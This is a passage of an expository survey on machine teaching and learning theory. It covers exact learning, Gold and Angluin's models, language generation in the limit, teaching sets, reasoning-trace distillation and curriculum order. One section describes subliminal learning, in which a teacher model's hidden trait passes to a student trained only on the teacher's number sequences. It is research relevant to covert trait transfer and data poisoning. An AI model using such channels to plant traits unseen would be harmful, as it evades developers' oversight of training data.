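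With ten groups, that is about 100 mistakes, whether the animals have 50 features or 50 million. If the learner hears only the right labels, the number of mistakes can grow with the number of features. For example, when one unknown feature out of a million decides the label, a learner who halves the candidates with each mistake can make about 20 mistakes, while a teacher who names the feature ends the search after one.

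This relies on the teacher choosing features that hold for whole groups, and people sometimes name one that has exceptions. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) proved that learning is still possible with an imperfect teacher, and that the number of mistakes still doesn't depend on the number of features.

### Telling compared with showing

All these results concern idealised teachers. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) measured how much language helps when people teach each other. In their first experiment, 208 pairs played an online game with shapes worth +1 or −1 each. There were eight kinds of shape, each pink or blue, square or triangular, and solid or hollow. Only the teacher could see the values. In each of ten rounds, the learner had eight seconds to collect shapes while the teacher watched. Then the teacher either sent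 chat messages or replayed the round as a demonstration.

The simplest rules depended on one feature, such as "pink is good". A harder one was "solid pink shapes and hollow blue shapes are good". At the end, each learner gave the value of all eight kinds. Language worked better than demonstration overall, and its advantage grew as the rules got harder. In the researchers' fitted model, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with language as with demonstration for the simplest rules, and about 3.6 times as high for the hardest.

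Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to infer a rule that was too simple, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.045). For example, if the teacher's path includes mostly solid pink shapes, a learner could conclude that "pink is good" or that "solid is good". Both fit what the learner saw, but both are simpler than the full rule, which a teacher can state in one sentence.

The second experiment, with 284 pairs, tested whether language works because it can refer to features. Half the teachers could see which objects were good but not their colour, shape or fill. They could still describe positions, as in "the top two on the left are bad", and one teacher gave the value of every object in every round. But most struggled, and the learners they taught in words scored lower than learners who saw demonstrations, even on the simplest rules. Demonstrations worked about as well as before,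 because a teacher can collect the good objects without knowing what they have in common.

In this experiment, 75% of demonstrations simply earned the highest possible score, unlike the detours in the coloured-tile experiment. With the harder rule, teachers found demonstrating easy, but learners struggled to work out what the demonstration meant. Teaching in words puts more of the burden on the teacher, who has to guess what the learner doesn't know. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) reports an earlier experiment in which many teachers immediately named the most valuable objects but took much longer to mention that triangles were worthless, if they mentioned it at all.

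Simulations give similar results for hard tasks. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) trained pairs of neural networks to teach each other, either by demonstration or in a language they developed themselves. Demonstration did better on easy tasks and language on difficult ones. Language also held up better when the teacher wasn't very competent.

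The human experiments used rules that fit into a sentence, which favours language. Sumers and colleagues point out that teachers of music, dance, cooking and sport rely heavily on demonstration even though they have large specialised vocabularies. Learners also couldn't reply, even to ask what a message meant. And each teacher had to use either words or actions, whereas a cookery teacher can chop an onion while explaining the grip.

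## What changes if the learner must be right on every case?

In exact learning, the goal is a correct answer on every input. Someone who has learned to add can add any two numbers, so a pupil who gets 99% of sums right has not fully learned to add. The idea is about as old as the theory of expected loss. Mark Gold published an early version in 1967, a year after Vapnik and Chervonenkis drafted their convergence results, and his definition of success doesn't use a probability distribution or an average.

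### Identification in the limit

Gold studied how a learner could work out a language from its sentences. A language here is any set of strings, and the learner has a list of candidate languages that includes the true one. The learner sees strings from the true language one at a time, in any order, and each one eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses a candidate. It identifies the language in the limit if all its guesses are right from some point on. Nobody tells the learner whether a guess is right, so it can reach the correct answer without knowing that it has.

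*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives an example with two candidate languages: all strings, and all strings of even length. The learner can guess "even length" until a string of odd length appears, then switch. This succeeds in the limit whichever language is true. But no fixed number of examples guarantees a right answer, because the first odd-length string may come after a million even-length ones.

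Identification in the limit is possible for every finite list of languages. Gold proved that it is impossible for some infinite lists, including the regular languages, which are those that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. Kleinberg and Mullainathan explain the difficulty with sets of integers. In a simplified version of their argument, the candidates are the set of all integers and, for every integer a, the set containing a and every integer above it.

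An adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "0 and above". The learner must eventually guess this, since otherwise it would fail when that is the true language. The adversary then shows −1 and continues upwards from where it had stopped, until the learner guesses "−1 and above". Then it shows −2, and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so the true language is "all integers", but the learner has guessed wrong infinitely often.

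Negative examples remove the difficulty. If a teacher eventually says whether each integer belongs, the learner can always name the first candidate on its list that fits every example so far. Each wrong candidate listed before the true one will eventually conflict with an example.

Cognitive scientists have used this contrast in arguments about how children learn language. If nobody tells children which sentences are wrong, something else must stop them from settling on a language that allows too many sentences. Johnson (2004) describes the argument that this must be an innate ability specific to language, and adds that views differ about what Gold's theorem shows. One reason for caution is that Gold's learner has to succeed even when the examples come in the worst possible order, and parents don't choose their sentences to make learning hard.

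### A teacher who answers questions

György and colleagues trace the term "exact learning" to a 1988 paper by Dana Angluin, who let the learner ask two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular input belongs to the target. In an equivalence query, it proposes a complete hypothesis, and the teacher either confirms the hypothesis or gives an input on which it is wrong. Angluin called a teacher who only answers these questions a "minimally adequate teacher".

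Questions like these can be very efficient. About 2,500 random examples were needed to learn a conjunction over twenty yes-or-no attributes, such as "red and not metal", with 1% error, but a learner that asks questions gets the rule exactly right after 21 of them. It first proposes that nothing qualifies, so the teacher has to give it something that does, perhaps a small red wooden ball. It then changes one attribute at a time and asks whether the result still qualifies. If a large red wooden ball does, size doesn't matter, and if a small red metal ball doesn't, the material matters. Angluin had already shown in 1987 that the two kinds of question are enough to learn any regular language efficiently, although Gold's learner can't identify the class of regular languages from positive examples.

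Equivalence queries are hard for a teacher to answer. Most people can say whether a metal ball qualifies, but few can compare two rules on every possible input. A teacher could test the hypothesis on random inputs instead, but passing would only show that the average error is probably low. A pupil who has learned "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to" would almost certainly pass.

### Worst-case loss

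György and colleagues argue that developers of general-purpose AI systems need exact learning because they don't know which inputs users will supply. Since no single distribution describes those inputs, a developer has to prepare for all of them. The resulting goal is to minimise

L*(θ) = sup over x of E[ℓ((x, Y), θ) | x]

where "sup" means the largest value over all inputs x (or the limit that the values approach, if there is no largest). The average E is only over the correct answer Y, in case the same input can have different correct answers. L*(θ) is also the highest expected loss that any distribution of inputs could produce, because a distribution can put all its weight on the worst input. With the zero-one loss and one right answer per input, L*(θ) is 0 for a model that is always right and 1 for a model that makes even a single mistake.

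The main example is the choice between "greater than" and "greater than or equal to", now with inputs of 100 binary digits. The learner reads each input as two 50-digit numbers, left and right. The two rules disagree only when these numbers are equal, and the chance of drawing such an input at random is 2^−50, or about one in a quadrillion.

The number of random examples needed to tell such rules apart follows from a short proof. Let p be the chance that a random input separates them. The chance that n independent examples all fail to separate them is

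(1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 1 − np

which is more than one half if n is below 1/(2p). When this happens, both rules give the same labels, so the learner has the same data in both cases and cannot output the right rule in both. For at least one of the rules, it therefore fails with a probability of at least 1/4. With p = 2^−50, the bound is 2^49 examples, or about 563 trillion. At a million examples a second, a learner would take nearly 18 years to see them.

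A teacher can show which of the two rules is correct by giving one equal pair with its label. A learner that had narrowed the possibilities to these two rules could also find out with one membership query.

The proof allows for learners that succeed on a given rule. For example, a learner that always answered "greater than or equal to", whatever the data, would need no examples if that were the target. György and colleagues therefore extend the bound to learners with certain symmetries. If all the training labels are flipped, such a learner learns the flipped rule, and if the input digits are rearranged, it learns the rearranged rule. Simple networks trained by gradient descent have these symmetries. If we exchange the two halves of every input and flip every label, "left is at least right" becomes "left is greater than right". A random input is as likely to be drawn as its exchanged version,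 so the network must fail equally often on both rules. With fewer than 2^49 examples, it fails on each at least a quarter of the time.

More training can also undo an exact solution. György and colleagues cite work by Guy Van den Broeck, who started a transformer with weights that solved a logic problem exactly and found that training it on examples of that problem could make it inexact. Even when every answer is right, the logarithmic loss is above zero because the model can always become more confident, so gradient descent keeps changing the weights.

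### Verification and recent evidence

One objection to exact learning is that it is hard to tell when it has succeeded. György and colleagues accept that testing a network on the comparison task might mean trying all 2^100 inputs. They hope that formal verification and research into the inner workings of networks will help, and reply that exactness can guide the design of algorithms even when it is hard to confirm. This is reasonable advice for researchers, but it fits less well with their safety argument. They warn that even an unlikely mistake could be catastrophic, and a developer can't rule one out without confirming exactness.

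Another objection is that systems trained by minimising loss keep getting better. György and colleagues concede that developers who add data wherever a model fails might eventually assemble a teaching set unintentionally. Some of their evidence of models failing is now old, such as a test in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, solved 0.6% of travel-planning problems.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of a question. Given four tries, all five could solve every group of related questions, so they had the ability but did not use it reliably.

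These figures overstate how often models fail at easy tasks, because the researchers started from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, while György and colleagues ask for exactness mainly in reasoning. But the test shows how far a high average can be from exactness. If errors were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right 89% of the time, and a hundred in a row only 5% of the time.

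### Exactness from an outside checker

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, with the help of the company's AI model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. Claude can make mistakes, as Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) points out, but Lean checks that each deduction follows from the rules of logic and accepted results. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the whole proof was also accepted by two other programs that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

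The certainty in this case comes from the checkers. In Angluin's terms, Lean answers a membership query (whether a text belongs to the set of valid proofs) but not an equivalence query about Claude (whether Claude is right on every problem). Even if Claude wrote a thousand faulty proofs for each good one, mathematicians using Lean would accept only the good one. A prover with a checker can be right whenever it gives an answer, but it may fail to find one.

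György and colleagues wrote in 2025 that when learning only guides a search and a symbolic system checks the result, poor learning slows the search but doesn't produce wrong answers. They saw that this approach is limited by its need for symbolic input. If a model translates a question from ordinary language, a mistranslation can lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement. With the Riemann hypothesis, the verifiers had to confirm that the Lean statement matched the original conjecture. Such a check is feasible for one famous statement but much harder for thousands of questions about tax law or shipping costs, two of the uses that György and colleagues have in mind.

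The proof therefore weakens the claim that an AI system must learn exactly before people can rely on its reasoning, at least where a checker exists. It doesn't affect the bound of 2^49 examples, which applies to a learner with only random examples and no checker.

### Learning a procedure from its steps

The learner itself can also become exact if the teacher shows it how to do the task. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small networks to do arithmetic on a grid of symbols that can grow as needed. At each step the network reads one cell, writes a symbol there and moves to a neighbouring cell. The training data are traces of an expert program that works on the grid in the same way, using the methods taught in school. A trace records what the expert read, what it wrote and where it moved, but not its internal state, such as whether it is carrying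 a 1. The network has to infer that state from the expert's behaviour.

| Task | Traces | Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |

The networks passed at all these lengths, and the researchers did not test anything longer. To pass, a network had to match every step the expert took, both on random numbers and on numbers made of one repeated digit. The repeated digits matter because an earlier system, the Neural GPU, handled random binary numbers a hundred times longer than those in its training but failed on some sums with long carries. Such sums, like the equal pairs in the comparison task, rarely turn up in a random test. Another network,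 with only 4,335 adjustable numbers, learned from 75 traces to carry out programs written on the grid. It saw five programs in training and also ran five new ones correctly.

Testing cannot establish that a network is right on every input, so Papazov and colleagues extracted a finite table of states and transitions from the trained networks and proved that the table follows exactly the same procedure as the expert on inputs of any length. Extending the proofs to the networks themselves requires further assumptions about numerical stability, which the researchers could support only by experiment.

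The traces matter because, as Gold also proved, no algorithm can identify every computable function in the limit from input-output pairs, even if the learner chooses the inputs. In earlier work, Papazov and Flammarion proved that traces of an expert's steps make this possible. Their general method searches through candidate programs and can take exponential time. They also proved that, when only certain starting inputs are allowed, no algorithm can learn every such procedure from a reasonable number of traces. The success with arithmetic is therefore an experimental finding about particular procedures.

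Papazov and colleagues trained the networks by ordinary gradient descent on a squared loss for the expert's next action. Their result supports the view of György and colleagues that teaching should include the process as well as the answers, but it also shows that minimising an average loss in training can lead to an exact procedure when the data show the steps and the network can keep track of where it is in them.

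### When many answers are correct

Requiring one particular answer makes less sense when a task has many right answers. A person learning to speak a language needs to produce valid sentences, but not necessarily the same ones as the teacher. Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the task in Gold's model to reflect this. After seeing each string from the true language, the learner outputs a string of its own. It generates in the limit if, from some point on, every string it outputs belongs to the language and has not yet been shown to it. As in Gold's model, the learner sees only valid strings and is never told whether its own are valid.

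This is far easier than identification. In the example with integers, a learner that has seen 5 can safely say 6 if 6 hasn't appeared yet, because every candidate that contains 5 also contains 6. The learner can keep naming a number larger than any it has seen forever, even if it never identifies the true language.

Suppose instead that each candidate consists of an arithmetic progression, such as 5, 12, 19 and so on, together with any finite set of other integers. The learner can never be certain that an unseen number is valid, because every number it has seen might be one of the extra integers. It can still take the two largest numbers it has seen, say 40 and 47, and continue the pattern with 54. Once all the extra integers have appeared and the two largest numbers come from the progression, every output is valid.

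Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some algorithm generates in the limit for any list of infinite languages, including an infinitely long list. If we set aside the cost of comparing languages, the method at step t is as follows:

1. Take the first t candidates and discard any that lack a string the learner has seen.
2. Keep a remaining candidate only if it lies entirely inside every remaining candidate before it on the list.
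3. Output an unseen string from the last candidate kept.

If a candidate listed before the true language doesn't contain all of it, the learner discards that candidate when one of the missing strings appears. Once all such candidates are gone and t is large enough to include the true language, the true language always passes the second step. Any later candidate that also passes lies inside the true language, so a string from the last candidate to pass is valid. Using the first candidate that fits would not work, because a language that was too large could stay at the front of the list for ever.

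A learner that must be right on every case may lose breadth. The last candidate it keeps may shrink as examples arrive, so it may produce valid strings from only a narrow part of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces little variety, and compare the invalid strings of the early steps to hallucinations. A language teacher would probably not be satisfied with a pupil who avoided mistakes by keeping to a few safe patterns.

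The theorem also requires that the candidates can be listed. *Language Generation in the Limit* (2025), a later paper about noise and missing examples, describes two collections that are too large to list. Every language in the first contains all the integers from some point upwards, and every language in the second contains all the negative integers. Languages in either collection may also contain any other integers. A learner can succeed on the first collection by saying 0, 1, 2 and so on, and on the second by counting down from −1. But no learner can succeed on the two combined, because it can't find out in time whether to count up or down.

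### How many mistakes, and how late

A guarantee "in the limit" doesn't bound when the learner makes its last mistake, and *Polynomial-Time Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) notes that this can take infeasibly long. It cites an algorithm by Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold that makes at most log₂ s mistakes, rounded up, when there are s candidate languages. For 1,000 candidates, that is at most ten mistakes.

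With infinitely many candidates, requiring only that the learner eventually stop making mistakes may be too weak a standard. *No-Regret Language Generation* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2026) gives an example in which each candidate language contains every string except a finite set. Since these languages can be put in a list, a learner can generate from them in the limit. But after any number of rounds, the excluded strings might include everything the learner has said so far, so its first thousand outputs could all be mistakes.

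In another of their examples, the standard is too strict. The possible outputs come in pools of 1, 2, 3 and more items, and each pool contains at most one invalid item. A learner that goes through the pools can always run into another invalid item, so no learner can guarantee that its mistakes will ever stop. Yet the first 100 pools hold 5,050 items, of which at most 100 are invalid, and this maximum share keeps falling as pools are added. Li and colleagues propose that the number of mistakes in T rounds should grow more slowly than T, at a rate that holds for every language that fits the examples. This brings back an average, but one taken over rounds in the worst case, without assuming anything about a distribution.

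They also found a link with Littlestone's online model. If d is the smallest number of mistakes that a learner can guarantee when it predicts labels and hears the right ones, then a generator that never hears whether its outputs are valid can keep its mistakes to the order of

d · log(1 + T/d)

In some classes, no generator can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The extra logarithm arises because the generator works without corrections.

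Other work measures coverage as well as mistakes. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) evaluates a generator by its precision, the share of its outputs that are valid, and its recall, the share of the language that it covers. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) applies the model to mathematics, with a hidden set of valuable statements inside a larger set of formally valid ones. A checker like Lean can keep a generator inside the larger set but can't identify which statements are worth proving. The paper argues that a generator has to produce trivia to cover the valuable statements.

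### What a verdict adds to a demonstration

A teacher can also respond to the learner's own attempts. Suppose a student translates a sentence every day, and each sentence has several acceptable translations. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) compares three kinds of teacher. The first shows the student one acceptable translation, the second also says whether the student's own was acceptable, and the third shows every acceptable translation.

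If one of the student's candidate rules always gives exactly the right set of answers, the number of mistakes the student can avoid depends on the class of rules and the kind of teacher. Pour and colleagues work out the best possible guarantee for each case. The differences are starker when no candidate is perfect. In that case they measure regret, defined as the student's mistakes minus the number of days on which the best candidate has the wrong set of answers.

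With demonstrations alone, regret can grow in proportion to the number of days T, even with only three candidate rules. With a verdict on each attempt, regret grows at most on the order of √(T · log T) for any class that can be learned from such verdicts when one of its rules is perfect, so the excess mistakes per day shrink towards zero. With the full set of answers, regret stays below a constant for some classes, including the class with three rules.

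Pour and colleagues note that training data for language models typically pair a prompt with one demonstrated answer, and that users may later say whether the model's own answer was acceptable. Their result gives a reason to value this feedback, because a learner that sees only good examples may never find out that its different answer was wrong.

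## How does the learner's own way of thinking affect what is learned?

Suppose a teacher wants to show when the first of two binary digits is at least as large as the second, and gives three examples: 0 and 0 (yes), 1 and 1 (yes), 0 and 1 (no). The only pair left is 1 and 0. A learner that can only separate the cases with a straight line has to answer "yes", which is correct. Many people would guess that the rule is "the two digits are equal" and answer "no". The two learners answer differently after seeing the same examples because they consider different rules.

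### Examples that suit one learner

György and colleagues proved a limit of 2d + 2 chosen examples for a maximum-margin learner. For d = 100 yes-or-no attributes, the limit is 202 examples out of about 10³⁰ possible inputs.

The proof starts from the boundary the learner would find if it trained on every input. That boundary depends only on the "yes" and "no" cases nearest to it. Its direction is a sum of differences between a nearest "yes" case and a nearest "no" case, each multiplied by a positive number. By a theorem of Carathéodory, d + 1 of these pairs are always enough to build the sum, however many there are. Each pair contains two examples, so 2d + 2 examples are enough. In the lesson above, the pairs are 00 with 01 and 11 with 01. Their differences are (0, −1) and (1, 0), which add up to (1, −1), or "left minus right".

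The choice of examples matters even among the nearest cases. A chosen set of examples for comparing two m-digit numbers only has to grow in proportion to m. When György and colleagues instead drew nearest cases at random, the number the learner needed grew exponentially with m.

They expect a neural network to do badly with the chosen set, but this is not an experimental result. Their reason is that the network's symmetries between input positions and between labels leave too many alternatives open. That can't be the whole explanation, because a maximum-margin learner has the same two symmetries. A more important difference is that a network can also draw curved boundaries, including the one for "equal". The teacher chose the 202 examples for a learner that always picks the straight boundary with the widest margin, and they leave a network free to do almost anything away from those examples.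 György and colleagues add that more powerful learners need larger teaching sets, which may be infeasible to compute.

The training method matters too. Gradient descent on a linear classifier eventually reaches the maximum-margin boundary, but in simulations it did so slowly, even with a good teaching set.

### A teacher who follows the learner's progress

A teacher can also choose each example after seeing what the previous ones did. Weiyang Liu and colleagues introduced this approach, iterative machine teaching, in 2017. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, describe it for a learner that takes one gradient step per example:

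w_new = w − η · g

Here w is the learner's current list of weights, g is the gradient of its loss on the example, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The teacher knows the target weights w*. From a small batch of candidates, it picks the example that will leave the learner closest to w*, which is the one with the largest value of

2η · (w − w*)·g − η² · ‖g‖²

The first term is large when the example pushes the learner towards the target. The second penalises large steps, which may overshoot.

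For example, suppose the learner predicts y = wx with w = 1, the truth is y = 3x, and the loss is the squared error. The teacher has three candidates:

| Example | New weight with η = 0.05 | New weight with η = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = 3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| x = 3, y = 9 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| x = 4, y = 12 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

The best example is x = 3 for the faster learner and x = 4 for the slower one. A person who knew that the rule had the form y = wx could divide y by x in any of the examples and find that w = 3.

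Choosing the best next example at each step isn't always the best plan for a whole lesson. The teacher may be unable to see the learner's weights, or may describe the examples with different features from the learner's. In either case, the learner reports its predictions for the batch, and the teacher looks for an example on which the learner's loss is high and its own is low, applying the same kind of penalty for large steps.

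### Learners that know they have a teacher

The learner in this method still treats each example as if it had come up by chance. Yuan and colleagues designed one that also asks why the teacher preferred this example to the others in the batch. Its update is

w_new = w − η · g_chosen − 2βη² · (g_chosen − g_average)

The average gradient covers the whole batch and gives more weight to examples that the learner thinks the teacher was likely to pick. The last term moves the learner further in the direction that distinguishes the chosen example from the rest. The number β measures how strongly the learner believes that the teacher picks helpful examples, and when β = 0 the formula is ordinary gradient descent. The formula adapts the pedagogical learner to models with continuous weights, where a table of every lesson and hypothesis would be impossible.

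Yuan and colleagues proved that this learner makes at least as much progress per step as the literal one if β is large enough and the chosen example is more useful than the runner-up. They tested the learner with batches of 20 on regression, image classification, simplifying equations and inferring rewards from demonstrations. It converged within 2,000 steps, by which point the literal learner with the same teacher had made only limited progress in most tasks.

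The teacher-aware learner's advantage came from the information about which example the teacher had picked. The learner also received the labels of the unchosen examples, but these don't explain the advantage, because a learner that averaged the gradients of all 20 examples did no better than one that used a single random example.

People also taught both learners which tiles on a small map were good or bad, by choosing the most helpful of ten arrows. The teacher-aware learner did significantly better on every map, though worse than with a machine teacher. By contrast, Milli and Dragan's pedagogical robot gained nothing from people who were trying to teach. The results probably differ because Yuan's learner had access to the person's ten options, and the person could see the learner's current estimates. The advantage disappeared with a teacher who picked at random, because the learner treated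 random choices as informative. With a teacher known to pick the least helpful examples, a learner could still learn well if β were set below zero.

### Seeing the same similarities

A teacher may know the subject and still misjudge which things look alike to the student. Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching*, measured the representational alignment between teacher and student by correlating the teacher's distances between items with the student's. The correlation is high when pairs that are close together for the teacher are also close together for the student.

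In their task, items sit on a grid and belong to categories such as its four quadrants. The teacher labels the item nearest the centre of each category. A student who gives every other item the label of its nearest labelled neighbour will do well. To create misalignment, the researchers swapped items on the teacher's grid, so that an item in the middle of a category for the teacher could be in a corner for the student.

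Simulated teachers of this kind taught 480 people. On blank grids, accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points for each 0.1 of alignment, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). On grids of dinosaur pictures, it rose by 1.4 points (p = 0.037). A perfectly accurate teacher with an alignment of 0.3 produced about the same accuracy as one with an alignment of 0.8 who got 40% of the labels wrong. The result for the second teacher is partly calculated, because the researchers worked out the effect of wrong labels after the experiment. The relationship between alignment and accuracy was less regular when the categories were columns, because many participants didn't go by the nearest neighbour at all, and alignment doesn't measure how students reason from what seems similar to them.

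### Which worked solutions suit which student

Developers often train a smaller language model on step-by-step solutions, or reasoning traces, written by a stronger one. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 teacher models solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems and trained five student models on each teacher's solutions. The table gives some of the students' average scores on four mathematics tests. The number in each student's name is its size in billions of weights.

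| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen-3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 22.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 33.0 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 26.5 | 34.2 |

DeepSeek-R1 was a better teacher than Qwen-3-8B for the largest student model but a worse one for the smallest. GPT-OSS-120B was good at solving problems but was a poor teacher for all three students.

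A student model doesn't always learn most from the solutions it finds most probable. In one comparison of six teachers, the student Qwen-2.5-7B scored 47.6 with the traces it found most probable, 52.0 with slightly less probable ones, and 42.7 with the least probable. Yang and colleagues therefore combined two measures of each token. Its surprisal is the student's logarithmic loss on it, and its rank is its place in the student's list of likely next tokens. They divide a solution's average rank by its average surprisal, and a lower ratio indicates a better solution for teaching that student. A token with a probability of 0.1 that is the student's second choice has a ratio of 2/2.3, or about 0.9. An obvious token (probability 0.9, first choice) has a ratio of 9.5, and a very strange one (probability 0.001, fiftieth choice) has a ratio of 7.2. The best solutions are therefore those whose tokens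 have a low probability but still rank near the top of the student's list. For a given student, this ratio put the teachers in nearly the same order as the final scores did, with an average rank correlation of 0.86.

The best choice also depends on how long the student trains. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) compared students trained on the most probable (familiar) of several solutions to each problem with students trained on the least probable (unfamiliar). After one pass through the data, familiar solutions were better for students of every size on nearly all of the ten tests. After five passes, they were still better for the models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, but unfamiliar solutions were better on six tests for the 7-billion model and on nine for the 8-billion model. When trained on unfamiliar solutions, the smallest model tended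 to copy out the question and repeat a wrong answer.

Dang and colleagues attribute the difference to size, but the 7-billion-parameter model was also specialised in mathematics and the 8-billion-parameter one came from a newer generation. Prior knowledge could therefore explain part of the result.

### Subliminal learning

A student's similarity to its teacher can matter even when the lesson is unrelated to what the student picks up. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then train a student on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes starts to name cats as its favourite animal.

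*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) compares two student models trained on the same million number sequences, all generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The student built from the same Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The student built from Llama, a different model family, named cats in only a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training.

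Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the weights that the two models start from. Suppose both start at θ₀, and learning to love cats has moved the teacher by a small amount Δ. On any input, their outputs then differ by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes with each weight. A gradient step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's moves its weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

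Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative, whatever the input. When the student imitates the teacher's numbers, its weights therefore also tend to move in the direction of loving cats. If the student started from different weights, Δ would be a change to another model's weights and the argument would no longer apply.

Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through numbers largely required a shared starting model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) later showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared starting model makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. Their small models differed in initial weights, the order of the original training data, or both. They counted a student as affected if it gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any untreated student did.

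| Teacher and student share | Students affected | Median rise in probability among those |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

They also found some transfer between models of different sizes and architectures. Many of the strongest results between different models came after long training that had damaged the student's command of language.

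Part of the signal was how often each number occurred. When Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers with random draws that matched the teacher's frequencies, students in one family of models still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, but those in another acquired only 5% to 36%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) examines the direction of internal activity that corresponds to a trait. Shifting a model's activity in this direction helps it predict text from a teacher with the trait, but most reliably when both are the same model.

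How far the student has already been trained matters too. Tang and colleagues also trained students to match a teacher's probabilities directly, using models saved at different points in their original training. Teachers saved very early could pass a preference to students saved later. Later teachers had stronger preferences but passed almost nothing to very early students.

### The order of examples

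The order of examples can also matter for a learner that changes a little with each one. Suppose each example moves a weight halfway towards that example's target value. If the first target is 10 and the second is 20, a weight that starts at 0 moves to 5 and then to 12.5. In the reverse order, it moves to 10 and stays there. The order makes no difference if both targets are the same.

In *The Free-Recipe Limit*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove a general result about the order of lessons for a simplified linear learner. They imagine a student with two textbooks who can reread them until nothing changes, finds no conflict between them, and never has to forget one to remember the other. That student ends up the same whichever book comes first. In this model, any effect of order must therefore come from limited study time, conflict between the lessons or forgetting.

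In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 9,973. The training set contained 300,000 examples, about 0.3% of the possible pairs, and only their order varied.

| Order of the same examples | Accuracy on new pairs | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted in a repeating pattern suited to the task | 99.5% | 487 |
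| Shuffled once, then always the same | 99.5% | 659 |
| Reshuffled on every pass | 0.30% | 5,000 |
| Sorted by the answer | 0.01% (chance) | 5,000 |

LeDoux's explanation is that each training step changes the gradient of the next. These effects cancel out when the order of the examples keeps changing and accumulate when it stays the same. The network's internal solution reflected the spacing of the sorted order, although no single example contained that spacing.

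This is weak evidence for the value of a teacher's plan, because nobody designed the order in the second row. A fixed order also keeps the same examples together in each batch of 256, which may contribute to the effect. LeDoux expects almost any fixed order to help with this task because of the task's repeating arithmetic structure, but leaves open whether the same is true of other tasks. LeDoux tried six random starts for each of the two successful orders, and one sorted run stalled at 20% to 25%. The two failures each come from only one start. When a similar network had plenty of examples of a smaller problem, a fixed order made learning only about 20% faster.

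Tests on language models have found less evidence that the order of teaching matters. Chen and colleagues made 761 training runs on mathematical skills. The largest effect of teaching one skill before another was 6.2 percentage points, but two repeats of the same comparison gave 1.0 and −1.5. Mixing two skills did reliably beat teaching them one after the other, by 4.8 points, and about three-quarters of that gain came from the models forgetting less of the skill taught first.

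Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, sorted a large body of text by measures such as the age at which people usually learn its words. Training in this order was more stable than training in random order for small models, but most of the difference had disappeared in models with 410 million weights. The sorting also changed when the models saw computer code, medical abstracts and web pages, so the benefit may not be due to putting easy text before hard text.

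### Learning without new data

People also learn when nobody shows them anything. A pupil who explains to herself why her method of subtraction works may discover that one of its steps is wrong. Someone who pictures a row of five gears can find that the last turns the same way as the first. A student who knows how water flows through pipes can guess what happens to a current when a wire gets thinner. In 2024, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo called this "learning by thinking" and included explanation, simulation and analogy among its forms.

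A theory that only counts examples can't explain how a pupil learns by thinking. Her thinking doesn't change which hypotheses fit the data, so by that count she has learned nothing. Classical information theory leads to a similar conclusion, because processing data by a fixed rule can't add information to it.

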